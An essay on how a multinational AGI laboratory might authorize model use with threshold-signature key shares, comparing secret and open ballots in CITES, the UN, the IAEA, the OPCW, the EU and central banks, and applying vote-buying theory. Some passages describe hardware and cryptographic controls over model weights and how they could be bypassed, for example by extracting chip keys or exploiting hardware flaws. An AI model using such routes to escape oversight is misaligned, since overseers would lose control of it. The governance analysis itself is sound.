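# Secret or attributable votes when states authorize actions with key shares

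## How using a key share becomes a vote

Threshold cryptography divides control of a cryptographic key among several holders, so that a set number of them must act together to use it. The key is a long secret number. Its holder can decrypt data that others have encrypted with a matching public key, and can produce digital signatures, which are short strings that anyone can check against the public key but nobody can forge without the secret key.

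Some writers on AI governance propose that governments develop advanced AI in a joint laboratory, with each member holding a piece of the key to the laboratory's models so that no member could copy or run a model alone. The key would protect each model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. A state would approve a motion by signing with its piece of the key. In an ordinary assembly, the rules of procedure determine who can find out how a state voted. In the laboratory, this would also depend on the design of the signature, and no rule could make a vote secret again once the signature had revealed it.

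### Shares, thresholds and combiners

A key share is one state's piece of the key. Under a t-of-n threshold, any t of the n share holders can act together. With a 6-of-9 threshold, for example, any six states can act but five cannot. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes the strict form of this guarantee, in which any t or more shares can rebuild the secret and fewer than t reveal no information about it.

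The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three states should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. State 1 receives f(1) = 10, state 2 receives f(2) = 13 and state 3 receives f(3) = 16. Two points determine a line, so states 1 and 2 can compute 2 × 10 − 13 = 7, and states 1 and 3 can compute (3 × 10 − 16) / 2 = 7. One state can't recover the secret alone, because lines through a single point can cross the vertical axis anywhere. A 6-of-9 threshold requires a curve with five random coefficients instead of one. Real systems also do the arithmetic modulo a very large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

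The dealer in this example has seen the whole key, which rival states will not like, but they can do without a dealer. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a method in which each site in turn adds its contribution to a joint public key and keeps only its own secret share, so nobody ever holds the whole secret key.

Rebuilding the key is a problem for an institution that expects to vote more than once, because after the first vote the computer that rebuilt the key still contains it, and that computer's owner needs no further votes. Threshold signing and threshold decryption avoid this. Each state computes with its own share and sends only a partial result, and a combiner, which can be a person or a machine, joins the partial results into the final signature or decryption. This works because the secret is a weighted sum of shares, and for suitable schemes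 the combiner can take the same weighted sum of the partial results. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* uses this step for joint data analysis. Every site supplies a partial decryption, an aggregator combines them, and every coefficient matches the unencrypted calculation to within 1.73 × 10⁻¹².

The weights in that sum depend on which states take part. States 1 and 2 multiplied their shares by 2 and −1, while states 1 and 3 would use 3/2 and −1/2. A combiner that works this way therefore has to know the signing set, meaning the states whose shares were used, even if no one else can identify it from the finished signature.

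### Forethought's nine founders

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, sets out a concrete plan for giving shares to governments. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The note takes Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation, as its model and names nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes are based on equity, of which the United States has 52%, the other eight founders together have 15%, and all countries in good standing share 10%. Later members can buy the remaining 23%, but companies that buy in get no vote.

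The plan would encrypt the model weights and distribute parts to the founders, who could open the weights only if two-thirds (six of nine) agreed. This is meant to guard against the United States defecting, for example by seizing the data centres once AGI exists. A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests making the split with Shamir's method "or a similar method". Forethought presents the note as work in progress, and its author has since become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

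The note contains two versions of the voting rule. In the main text, a major decision such as releasing weights or deploying a model needs two-thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty text in the appendix requires two-thirds of vote share and leaves the founders' test out. It does not provide for the divided weights either. The gap matters because the two ballot rules and the key threshold empower different states:

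| Rule | Can a motion pass without the United States? | Who can block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Major decision, main text (two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders) | No | The United States alone, or any four founders |
| Major decision, draft treaty (two-thirds of votes) | No | The United States alone; the other eight founders together cannot |
| Opening the weights (six of nine key shares) | Yes, with any six of the other eight founders | Any four founders |

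Vote shares in the table are percentages of all equity. Under the draft treaty, the United States needs about 15 points beyond its own 52, and it could get them from later members and countries in good standing, without any other founder. If companies bought the whole 23% and only equity that carries votes were counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions alone. The key threshold would then be the other founders' only check. But the threshold also means that six founders could lawfully lose a vote to the United States and still be able to open the weights. Anyone drafting such a treaty has to decide whether using the keys carries out a vote already taken or is itself the vote.

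### One authorization, from motion to action

Suppose the nine founders consider a motion to run a new model for thirty days in one data centre. In a design that combines threshold signatures with locked hardware, the decision would go through these steps.

1. The secretariat writes the motion as an exact digital message. It identifies the model, the permitted action, the place and the expiry date, and it includes a one-time number that the hardware has issued. The number stops anyone from reusing an old approval.
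2. Each delegation consults its capital. If the answer is yes, the delegate passes the message to the device that holds the state's share, and the device returns a partial signature on that message and no other. A state that does not approve sends nothing.
3. The combiner collects the partial signatures, checks them, and joins six of them into one signature under the laboratory's public key. With five it can produce nothing. It cannot forge an approval, though it can lose or delay one.
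4. The chips check the signature against the public key. If it verifies, they decrypt the weights and run the model on the stated terms. Otherwise the weights stay locked.

Engineers have worked out parts of the last step. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes thousands of small circuits spread across a chip. Each issues a one-time number and keeps its part of the chip working only if an authorizer returns a valid licence for that number. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how a chip can detect counterfeit licences by checking them against the authorizer's public key, which is stored in memory that nobody can modify. Personal computers check the signature on their start-up software in a similar way. Neither mechanism depends on how many parties made the signature, so a chip that can check one regulator's licence can also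 check a joint signature from six states, if the joint signature has the same form.

A state that can break the hardware protecting a model's weights does not need anyone's key share to use them. Developers can encrypt weights so that only chosen chips can decrypt them, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts that this would survive a physical attack that extracts a chip's private key, unless makers harden the chips substantially. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, warns that even the most advanced secure-hardware deployments rely on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if compromised. The nearest application is cryptographic approval of training runs by several governments, which the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates "speculative", adding that "No prototype exists."

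No laboratory divides its keys among states. The closest project is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched on 2 December 2026. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of states will own a non-profit research company and supply it with public computing time. The founders have yet to set up the consortium or the company, or to decide the terms on which the laboratory will publish its models. The article does not mention split keys. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. The year's other large initiative is a non-binding call by 22 leaders concerning a possible United Nations body for standards and verification, reported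 in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

Proposals from 2025 took other routes to joint control. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, looked to the highest-security biological laboratories for operating rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discussed sending the finished weights to licensed bodies in each member country. Each country would then have a working copy, so the members would have nothing left to vote on with key shares.

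### What a used share records

A partial signature is evidence that someone used a particular state's share on a particular message. The other members infer from it that the state consented. They are usually right, but they can be wrong if a thief has the signing device, a delegate ignored instructions, or a tampered screen showed the delegate a different motion from the one the device signed.

A key share can record only consent. Suppose six founders sign the thirty-day motion and three do not. Of those three, one government may have refused, another may not have received instructions in time, and the third may have had a broken device. The joined signature is the same whatever their reasons. It can also omit a supporter, since a combiner that already has six partial signatures may ignore a seventh that arrives an hour later. A state's absence from the signing set is therefore weak evidence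 that it opposed the motion. If only five founders sign, there is no joined signature, and the laboratory has no record of the motion unless somebody keeps minutes.

This ambiguity helps a state that wants to obstruct. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes AI hardware that accepts new rules only when all, or a large fraction, of the participating states have signed them. It also describes the danger that one state secretly finds a flaw in the hardware, escapes the rules, and then blocks the repair by withholding its signature. The state can pass this off to the other members as a technical fault for as long as it likes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question. A treaty can set a deadline and treat silence as refusal, which settles the outcome but leaves the reason for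 the silence unknown. To record refusals, the laboratory has to ask states to sign a separate message declaring them.

### Who might learn a vote

Treaty bodies choose between open and secret ballots partly by asking who would be watching, and key shares make the list of watchers longer. Five audiences matter:

- The delegate's own government gives the instructions and usually owns the device, so it can inspect the device's log. If the delegate controls both, the capital may have only the delegate's word.
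- Other members can reward or punish a vote, and they also have an honest interest in knowing whether an ally kept a promise. In some schemes the signers must exchange messages before they sign, and so they learn of one another.
- The combiner and the laboratory's staff see who sends a partial signature and when. Network records can disclose this even where the signature itself does not.
- An auditor or a court would normally look only after something has gone wrong, and under a procedure that the members have agreed.
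- The public, which includes journalists, companies and hostile states, sees the finished signature and whatever log the laboratory publishes.

A designer can decide separately what each audience learns. Some signature schemes show everyone which states approved, others hide this, and a few hide it from the public but let an auditor with a key see it.

### Accountability and secrecy

People who ask for accountability in such a laboratory can mean different things, and a scheme that provides one kind of accountability may not provide another.

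Attributing an authorized decision means finding out which states approved a motion that passed. If the thirty-day run ends in an accident, the injured parties will want to know which six founders signed, and they can find out if the scheme preserves the signing set.

Misuse of shares outside any vote is a separate problem. Six delegates might collude, or an intruder might steal six shares, and unlock the weights without a motion. If the hardware requires a signature and stores it, an auditor would find one that matches no motion and could ask whose shares produced it. If the conspirators can pool Shamir shares and rebuild the key, nothing they later do with it would identify any state. Members could agree to trace such misuse and still keep votes secret, since the misuse is not part of a vote.

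A parliament needs to know how its own state voted to judge its government, but it doesn't need to know how the other eight voted. It does need a record of refusals as well as approvals, because if a delegate missed the deadline, the minister could claim to have opposed the motion and nothing in the signature would contradict this.

Voting researchers have defined three protections that conflict with these demands. Ballot secrecy means that nobody outside the vote can learn how a given state voted, beyond what the published result implies. Receipt-freeness means that a voter cannot prove to others how it voted, even if it wants to. Coercion resistance means that a voter can follow its own choice even when someone dictates its vote, demands its credentials or orders it not to vote, because that person cannot tell whether it obeyed.

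A plain threshold signature is not receipt-free for a state that approves. The state's partial signature is a receipt for its vote, and anyone who has the public counterpart of its key share can check it. The government can show this signature to its parliament or to a foreign power that paid for the vote. A state that refuses has nothing comparable to show.

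## When treaty bodies vote openly and when in secret

Treaty bodies usually elect people by secret ballot. Each conference adopts its own rules of procedure, and these differ on whether other votes can be secret too. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) has had the longest and best documented argument over this. Its members have changed their rule on secret ballots twice, and several later attempts to change it again have failed.

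CITES has 185 member states, called Parties. They may trade species on its Appendix I only in exceptional circumstances, and they must control trade in species on Appendix II to keep it sustainable. The Parties meet every two or three years. Changing either list requires a two-thirds majority of those present and voting (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23 November*, 2025). A listing can deprive a fishing fleet or an ivory exporter of its market, so other governments have good reason to care how a state votes.

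### The ten-seconder rule

States normally vote openly under CITES's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (2022). After an electronic vote, a screen in the hall shows how each state voted, and the summary record includes the list. Any state can demand a roll-call. Ballots are secret for electing officers and for choosing the next host country, if there is more than one candidate. On any other matter, one representative may request a secret ballot, although this method "shall not normally be used". If ten others second the request, the chair must hold a secret vote.

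When CITES votes by secret ballot, the chair still announces how many states voted yes, voted no and abstained, and in practice also names the states that seconded the request for secrecy. Delegates may explain their votes before or after the ballot, but outsiders can't check the explanations against the votes. When states are choosing a host country, the chair doesn't have to announce the totals. If the chair names only the successful country, this is a winner-only result.

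One state can demand a roll-call vote, but a secret ballot takes a request from eleven, so the two requests can conflict. CITES's *Secret ballots* (2004) concluded that the request for secrecy must take precedence, since otherwise any single state could block every secret ballot by asking for a roll-call. The treaty's Secretariat, which wrote that paper, also runs the count. In 2002 Ecuador proposed that a representative of the Parties observe the count, but the officers of the meeting declined, saying they fully trusted the Secretariat.

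### From one request to ten seconders

From 1976 to 1985, a single state could make any CITES vote secret. No state did so at the first three meetings. There was one secret vote in 1983 and six in Buenos Aires in 1985, which slowed that meeting considerably, according to CITES's *Recours au scrutin secret* (2004). In 1987 the Parties responded by requiring a majority vote in favour of secrecy, and that preliminary vote could not be secret.

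In March 1994 Zimbabwe pointed out that a state under pressure to vote a certain way had to support secrecy in front of the states pressing it, which would then suspect that it meant to vote differently. The representative of the United States, the next host country, responded by asking whom a delegation answers to, since one that answers to its own government should not need to vote in secret. The representative also complained that secret ballots took a long time.

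CITES's *Mejorar la transparencia de las votaciones durante las reuniones de la Conferencia* (2012) reproduces the minutes of this debate and of the conference in Fort Lauderdale that November. The draft required only five seconders for a secret ballot but let the chair refuse a request. The United Kingdom objected to this power and proposed ten seconders instead. Colombia wanted secret ballots to be the normal procedure. The United States wanted to keep the old rule but gave way when the chair explained that secret ballots were meant for exceptional circumstances. The conference adopted the British version. Australia, the United States and Zimbabwe then declared that they would always make their own votes public, although one of them had asked for secret ballots to be easier to obtain.

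### Sixty-nine secret votes

Secret ballots did not remain exceptional. The Secretariat counted 69 of them at the six meetings from 1997 to 2010, leaving out the votes on host countries:

| Year of meeting | Secret votes |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 18 |
| 2000 | 13 |
| 2002 | 17 |
| 2004 | 5 |
| 2007 | 3 |
| 2010 | 13 |

Forty-eight of the 69 concerned marine species or other marine subjects, such as whales, turtles, sharks and corals; 17 concerned the African elephant or the ivory trade; and four concerned other subjects. States asked for secrecy where a valuable trade was at stake and campaigners were watching.

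The outcomes listed in the Secretariat's paper do not favour one camp. In 1997 the committee that handles listings voted in secret to loosen controls on the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe. Every secret vote on loosening controls on whales failed. The full conference also reversed some of the committee's decisions within a single meeting. In 2002 the committee refused to list the whale shark and the basking shark, and the full conference listed both. In 2010 the committee agreed to list the porbeagle, another shark, and the full conference rejected the listing. All six votes on sharks were secret. Some states must have changed sides, abstained or been absent for one of the two votes, but an outsider can't tell which, or whether a new argument or a private bargain moved them.

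Israel said in 2000 that too many secret ballots weakened governments' responsibility to their electors. Chile calculated in 2002 that eleven representatives could now impose a secret ballot, compared with eighty under the old majority rule, and proposed raising the threshold to one-third of those present. Antigua and Barbuda, Cuba, Guinea, Namibia and South Africa opposed the higher threshold because they saw secret ballots as protection against undue pressure during meetings. China added that the process remained transparent because delegates were free to explain their votes. However, nobody can check those explanations against a secret ballot, so this transparency depends on delegates telling the truth.

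### The fight in Bangkok

The European Union returned to the subject after the 2010 meeting. It complained that states could not verify whether the electronic voting system had recorded their votes correctly, which led to the on-screen display. It also proposed restoring the 1987 majority rule for secret ballots. CITES's *Proposal to improve transparency of voting during meetings of the Conference* (2013) gives its reasons. The treaty had grown from 120 Parties in 1994 to 175, so ten seconders were a much smaller share of the membership. The EU also argued that secret ballots made it impossible to know whether states were applying the agreed criteria for listing species. Chile and Mexico separately proposed a one-third threshold, arguing in CITES's *Proposed amendment to Rule 25 on methods of voting* (2013) that governments are accountable to the people they serve. Both proposals would also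 have banned secret ballots on whether to hold a secret ballot.

China and Japan opposed both, and CITES's *Summary record of the second plenary session* (2013) reports their view that the existing rule struck a satisfactory balance between transparency and democracy. The meeting then stalled on how large a majority it needed to change its own rules, which the convention does not specify. The Secretariat thought a simple majority was enough, because rules for conducting a meeting are procedural. Egypt replied that secret ballots were a question of substance, for which CITES requires a two-thirds majority. Guinea and Ghana worried about how a simple majority would affect smaller Parties.

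When the chair, Øystein Størkersen of Norway, ruled for a simple majority on 5 March, Japan appealed. Some delegates shouted and others banged their placards, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 5 March 2013* (2013), and Størkersen called it "the most contentious issue I have ever had on my plate". The Parties voted the next morning. CITES's *Summary record of the fourth plenary session* (2013) gives these counts:

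| Question | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require two-thirds to change the rules (Japan's appeal) | 71 | 56 | 3 | Accepted |
| Require 40 seconders (Colombia) | 67 | 60 | 4 | Rejected |
| Require a simple majority for secrecy (EU) | 62 | 62 | 5 | Rejected |
| Require 25 seconders (United States) | 41 | 91 | 1 | Rejected |
| Require one-third (Mexico and Chile) | 66 | 64 | 2 | Rejected |
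| Ban secret ballots on whether to vote in secret (Mexico and Chile) | 67 | 50 | 11 | Rejected |

Japan's appeal needed only a simple majority, and it set the majority required for the morning's later votes. With these counts, both parts of the proposal from Mexico and Chile would have passed by simple majority. The EU's proposal tied, so it would have failed under either rule. Colombia's result is less certain because Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 March 2013* (2013) reverses the two figures, but it fell short of two-thirds in either version.

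China asked for a secret ballot every time and always found at least 25 seconders, so the rule's defenders could use secret ballots to protect the rule. The last proposal in the table would have stopped this, but it too was defeated in a secret ballot. *Governments strike a blow against transparency*, from the campaigning coalition Species Survival Network, called for an early review. Campaigners could not tell from the record which governments to blame, only which had seconded the requests for secrecy. These included Japan, Guinea, Namibia, Iceland, Russia and Cuba.

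The 2016 meeting took up the question again and referred it to a working group chaired by Canada. CITES's *Review of the Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (2018) reports that the group was about equally divided, so the chair left the rule unchanged. Most members wanted the rules to state the two-thirds requirement for amendments, but the amendment clause in the 2022 version still gives no figure. A body that expects to argue about secrecy would do well to set the majority needed for amendments at the start.

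Delegates used secret ballots again in Samarkand in 2025, at a meeting with 46 rounds of voting. Japan requested one on an EU proposal to control trade in all species of freshwater eel. The proposal failed with 35 votes for, 100 against and 8 abstentions (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025), so the side that asked for secrecy won easily. The Jakarta Post's *Wildlife trade body rejects new eel protections* (2025) described secret ballots as relatively uncommon at that meeting. The Parties also rejected three Namibian proposals on rhinoceroses and ivory by secret ballot, as Down To Earth's *CITES CoP20* reports, and held another on guggul, a medicinal shrub, on the last day.

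### Thresholds in other treaties

Other conferences have set the bar for a secret ballot on substance at very different heights. The table follows the comparison that the CITES Secretariat and the EU made for the Bangkok meeting:

| Body | What it takes to make a vote on substance secret |
|---|---|
| Convention on Biological Diversity, Stockholm Convention on pollutants, UN climate convention | One Party asks |
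| CITES | One Party asks and ten second |
| Convention on Migratory Species, Ramsar Convention on wetlands | A simple majority agrees |
| International Whaling Commission, Bern Convention on European wildlife | Not available; secret ballots only for elections and venues |
| UN General Assembly | Not available; secret ballots only for elections |

By this measure CITES is in the middle, stricter than the climate and biodiversity treaties. Secret ballots cause no disputes under those two treaties because their bodies almost never vote. Scanlon and Zhou (John Scanlon was CITES secretary-general at the time of the Bangkok meeting) point out that the climate and biodiversity conventions decide by consensus, while the CITES rules oblige the chair to call a vote when consensus fails. A permissive rule on secret ballots therefore matters little in a body that rarely votes.

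In October 2022, Russia asked the General Assembly to depart from its practice and hold a secret ballot on a resolution condemning Russia's claimed annexation of four Ukrainian regions. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that Western lobbying would make it difficult for states to take positions in public. Albania moved for an open vote, and on 10 October the Assembly agreed by 107 votes to 13, with 39 abstentions. Two days later it adopted the resolution by 143 to 5, with 35 abstentions. At least 36 of the states that condemned the annexation had therefore not voted for an open ballot, though some may have been absent or had no view on the procedure.

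Elections in the Assembly remain secret, and Russia has done better in them than in open votes. In April 2022, 24 states openly opposed suspending it from the UN Human Rights Council. In October 2023, 83 states voted by secret ballot to return it to the Council, too few for it to win a seat. The votes were on different questions and eighteen months apart, so secrecy may explain only part of the gap.

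The International Whaling Commission kept its votes on whaling open despite years of pressure from Japan. At the 2006 meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, a Japanese proposal for secret ballots lost by 33 votes to 30. Japan and its allies, several of them small Caribbean and Pacific states, said secret ballots would protect such countries from stronger governments and from campaigners who threatened their tourism. Opponents suspected Japan of buying votes with fisheries aid, which Japan denied, and wanted each vote on the record so that people could compare it with the aid. In those years, many of the same governments also voted on the same whales at CITES, which allowed secret ballots.

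### Nuclear and chemical weapons bodies

The bodies that police weapons treaties have stakes most like those of a joint AI laboratory. They vote in secret when choosing people and openly on contested decisions about states.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, has a 35-member Board of Governors and a General Conference of all its member states. Both ordinarily vote by show of hands, or by roll call if a member asks for one. The Board chooses the agency's director general by secret ballot, with a two-thirds majority required. In July 2009, after several inconclusive ballots, it chose Yukiya Amano by 23 votes to 11, the minimum needed given one abstention. That abstention may have settled the election, and the secret ballot protected the governor who abstained from the losing side.

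The Board's votes on resolutions, however, can become public even though it meets in private. In June 2025 it voted 19 to 3 to find Iran in breach of its obligations on nuclear inspections. Everyone in the room could see who raised their hands, and within hours diplomats had told reporters that Russia, China and Burkina Faso had voted against.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also votes openly on measures against a member and secretly in elections. In April 2021 its conference voted openly, 87 to 15, to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its vote. In November 2023 the conference elected members of its Executive Council by secret ballot, and Russia lost its seat for the first time. Russian diplomats could see how many states had not supported them, but no official record showed which ones.

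### Public votes after private bargaining

The Council of the European Union, in which ministers of the member states adopt laws jointly with the European Parliament, publishes some votes but keeps most of its discussions private. The Treaty on European Union requires it to meet in public when it deliberates and votes on a draft law. The Council then publishes how each government voted, along with any statement a government wants to attach.

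By the time the Council votes, officials and ambassadors have usually settled the text in closed meetings. The country chairing the Council seldom calls a vote it expects to lose, so when a minority of governments blocks a proposal, there may be no record of which ones did. CITES, by contrast, has to put contested proposals to a vote, so it publishes totals for proposals that fail as well as those that pass.

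The EU's Court of Justice and the European Ombudsman have both pushed the Council of the EU to be more open about which governments take which positions. The Council once released a document to the campaign group Access Info Europe with the governments' names blacked out, arguing that naming them would leave delegations less room to change position. The Court ruled against the Council in 2013. A court order can only reveal names that the Council has recorded, and in 2018 the Ombudsman found maladministration in the Council's failure to systematically record governments' positions in its preparatory meetings.

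### Delayed and unattributed disclosure by central banks

Central banks limit what they disclose by delaying it or leaving out names. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee names the members who voted for and against a decision the day it is made. Minutes follow three weeks later and summarize the discussion, mostly without names. Full transcripts, with names, come out after about five years.

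The committee's staff had been taping meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and many members believed that the staff erased the tapes afterwards. In 1993, under pressure from Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the banking committee of the House of Representatives, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that transcripts existed and began to publish them with the five-year delay. Members who spoke before then had not expected publication. A delay protects speakers only if everyone knows before they speak how long it is and what it covers.

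The statute of the European Central Bank (ECB) makes the meetings of its Governing Council confidential, and the bank does not publish how individual members voted. Since 2015 it has published an account of each monetary policy meeting about four weeks afterwards. The account reports the arguments and roughly how much support each had, without naming who made them. Detailed records stay closed for thirty years. Most members are governors of national central banks, but they are supposed to set policy for the whole euro area. If the ECB published their votes, governments and newspapers at home could judge them by whether they had served the national interest. Critics argue that the public needs to see how officials vote in order to assess them.

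### Who wants secrecy, and for what

Electing people is the one use of secret ballots that hardly anyone opposes. The EU, Mexico and Chile all kept it in their proposals to CITES. A state that votes against a candidate will be subject to that person's power if he or she wins, and may face a grudge from the candidate's government if he or she loses. Choosing a host country raises similar problems, since rejecting an invitation can offend. A parliament also has less at stake in how its government voted on a chairman than in how it voted on a ban.

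States disagree about which risk is worse. Those that have wanted secret ballots available, among them Japan, China and a number of African and Caribbean governments, fear outside pressure from powerful donors, trading partners or campaign groups. Those that want names on the record, including the EU, the United States, Australia, Israel, Mexico and Chile, worry more that governments will avoid accountability to their own voters or sell votes that nobody can trace. There is evidence from outside diplomacy on whether secret ballots reduce bribery.

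The American question of 1994, about whom a delegation answers to, distinguishes the cases better than the size of the stakes does. A delegate to CITES or the OPCW votes on a government's instructions, so it is reasonable to expect that government to defend the vote. An ECB governor is supposed to ignore instructions, and publishing the vote would make it easier for others to enforce them. Zimbabwe's point still stands, though, because a government can be answerable at home and still face threats from abroad.

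States also change their positions on secret voting. Colombia suggested in 1994 that CITES vote in secret by default, but later proposed in Bangkok to make a secret ballot four times as hard to obtain.

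## Deciding what a secret vote should protect against

The disputes at CITES did not settle whether secret ballots reduce bribery. One argument for secrecy is that a buyer who can't see a state's vote can't check that it voted as agreed. But secrecy also protects the seller, because a delegate who took money to ignore instructions, or a minister who traded a vote for aid, can deny it at home.

How much weight each argument deserves depends on who is selling the vote. A company might bribe a founding state's delegate without his government's knowledge. The government can catch this by reading the log of the state's own signing device, even if outsiders can't see the vote. But if another government offers the whole state a trade deal and the cabinet accepts, the government is the seller. Only its parliament, its press or the other members would object, and they would need to know how the state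 voted.

### Buying nine founders for nine dollars

Dal Bó (2004) showed in *Bribing Voters* that open votes can make a committee very cheap to bribe. His example has a property developer and three neighbours, but the argument holds for a committee of any size that does not require unanimity.

Suppose an outsider wants the nine founders to release a model's weights, and each founder would lose 100 million dollars if they did. The motion needs six approvals and everyone can see who approved. The outsider makes each founder the same offer: one dollar for approving, plus 100 million dollars if its approval turns out to be decisive, meaning that exactly six founders approved and it was one of them. Each founder can then reason as follows:

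- If four or fewer of the others approve, the motion fails whatever I do, and approving earns me a dollar.
- If six or more of the others approve, the motion passes whatever I do, and approving earns me a dollar.
- If exactly five of the others approve, my approval costs me 100 million, but the outsider repays that and adds a dollar.

Approving is better for each founder in every case, so all nine approve. No single approval is then decisive, because the other eight are enough without it. The outsider owes nine dollars, and the founders together lose 900 million. Offers to seven founders would have been enough. Discussing the plan beforehand doesn't help the founders, since one that promises to refuse is still better off approving when the time comes.

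The scheme fails under unanimity because every approval is decisive, so the outsider would owe the full 900 million. A nine-of-nine key threshold would give this protection, but any founder could then block everything. Dal Bó also considers letting the committee switch to unanimity after the outsider has made its offers. If any one member can force the switch, the outsider can no longer buy a decision that harms the members more than it benefits the outsider, but this again gives every member a veto in effect.

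The outsider needs two other things. The founders must believe its promises, which is plausible if it is a large power that will be dealing with the same governments for decades. It must also see the complete vote. A threshold signature might accidentally prevent this, because the combiner can leave out late approvals, and the outsider then can't tell whether any approval was decisive unless it learns from the combiner how many arrived. A roll-call of all nine would show it the complete vote.

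### The price of a secret vote

With a secret ballot, the outsider can base payment only on whether the motion passes. It must promise six founders slightly more than $100 million each, which raises the total from $9 to about $600 million. However, Dal Bó finds that a buyer who can see the votes but simply pays for each approval must also spend about $600 million, so secrecy makes no difference to that buyer's costs.

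This fits the results of *On the Buyability of Voting Bodies* (Vardy and Morgan, 2007), which treats a secret ballot as a rule that forces interest groups to pay for outcomes instead of votes. They find that it works well when several groups compete to buy the decision but much less well when there is only one. A designer should therefore ask how many buyers are likely. A motion to release weights might attract several, including rival powers and companies, while a motion that only the United States cares about might attract one.

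Dal Bó then adds accountability, a cost that a government bears at home if people see it approve a bad motion. The buyer now has to cover this cost for each government it buys. It can buy seven founders, none of them decisive, and pay each only the cost at home. Or it can buy exactly six and pay each for the cost at home and the 100 million as well. (Dal Bó's general formula has the buyer pay all the members, but his own argument shows that one more than the threshold is enough.) The cheapest prices for our example, in millions of dollars, are:

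| Cost at home of being seen to approve | Open vote | Secret vote, if people at home blame nobody | Secret vote, if people at home blame every government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost nothing | 600 | 600 |
| 50 | 350 | 600 | 900 |
| 100 | 700 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 1,400 | 600 | 1,800 |

The right-hand column follows Dal Bó's assumption that voters who can't identify the culprits will throw out the whole committee. On that assumption, secrecy never makes a decision cheaper to buy. Open voting still has one advantage, because it lets voters remove only the corrupt members over time.

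I would not expect the assumption to hold for nine governments, each of which answers to a different parliament.

 

Under a secret vote, a government can tell its own parliament that it voted against, and nobody can prove otherwise. In that case the middle column applies, and open voting makes the decision more expensive to buy once the cost at home exceeds about 86 million, six-sevenths of the direct loss. The argument that secrecy lets a bought government escape notice therefore holds only where people at home would notice the sale and mind it.

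Voters often wouldn't mind their government selling its vote. Dal Bó points out that a buyer can promise benefits to the constituents instead of to their representative, who then suffers no political harm. He considers this difficult for an ordinary lobby and easier for a national government handing out public projects. Between states it is the normal way to buy a vote, since aid, computer chips and defence guarantees go to the country. Voters may thank a minister who got a good deal, and the open vote is then back in the top row of the table.

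Dal Bó's model leaves out threats, which work differently from bribes. A power that threatens to cut off any state that refuses never has to act if every state complies, so open votes favour states that can make such threats. Under a secret ballot, the threatening power would have to punish all nine founders when a motion failed, including those that supported it. This is probably the best reason for secrecy among states of very unequal strength, although a power willing to punish everyone could still get its way.

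### What a buyer can still pay for

A secret ballot usually leaves the totals visible, and a vote buyer can use them. Dal Bó describes complicated offers that depend on the share of votes in favour and could win a unanimous vote for negligible bribes. He doubts that they would work in a general election because the buyer would have to advertise the bribes in the mass media. In a nine-member body, the buyer would need only nine conversations, so this obstacle disappears. Voters could still upset the scheme by voting unpredictably. Vardy and Morgan find that voting bodies are uniquely at risk when buyers can pay according to both votes and vote shares.

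Repeated dealings make it even easier to buy secret votes. In *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot*, a broker pays future bribes only if the candidate's votes reach a set level. The broker doesn't need to see anyone's ballot if results for small groups are available. Nine governments are a smaller group than the voters at almost any polling station, and they would vote together for years. Announcing only the winning option would hide the totals from the buyer.

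The buyer can also pay people not to vote. Morgan and Vardy (2012), in *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot*, find that this is never the best strategy when ballots are open. Under a secret ballot, they find, the buyer does best to pay lukewarm supporters to vote and lukewarm opponents to stay at home. More people then vote against their own preferences than under an open ballot, and buying the election may cost less. Data on more than 500 parliamentary elections in nineteenth-century Britain offer some support, suggesting that candidates moved their spending from buying votes to buying turnout after ballots became secret.

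Paying for abstentions can help pass a proposal at CITES because, as Scanlon and Zhou explain, abstentions don't count towards the two-thirds majority. A proposal with 88 votes for and 60 against would fail, but it would pass if 16 of the opponents abstained. In a laboratory with a six-of-nine threshold, paying an opponent to stay silent achieves nothing, since silence already has the same effect as refusal. But a buyer who wants to block a motion can pay four founders to stay silent, and each can blame a broken device.

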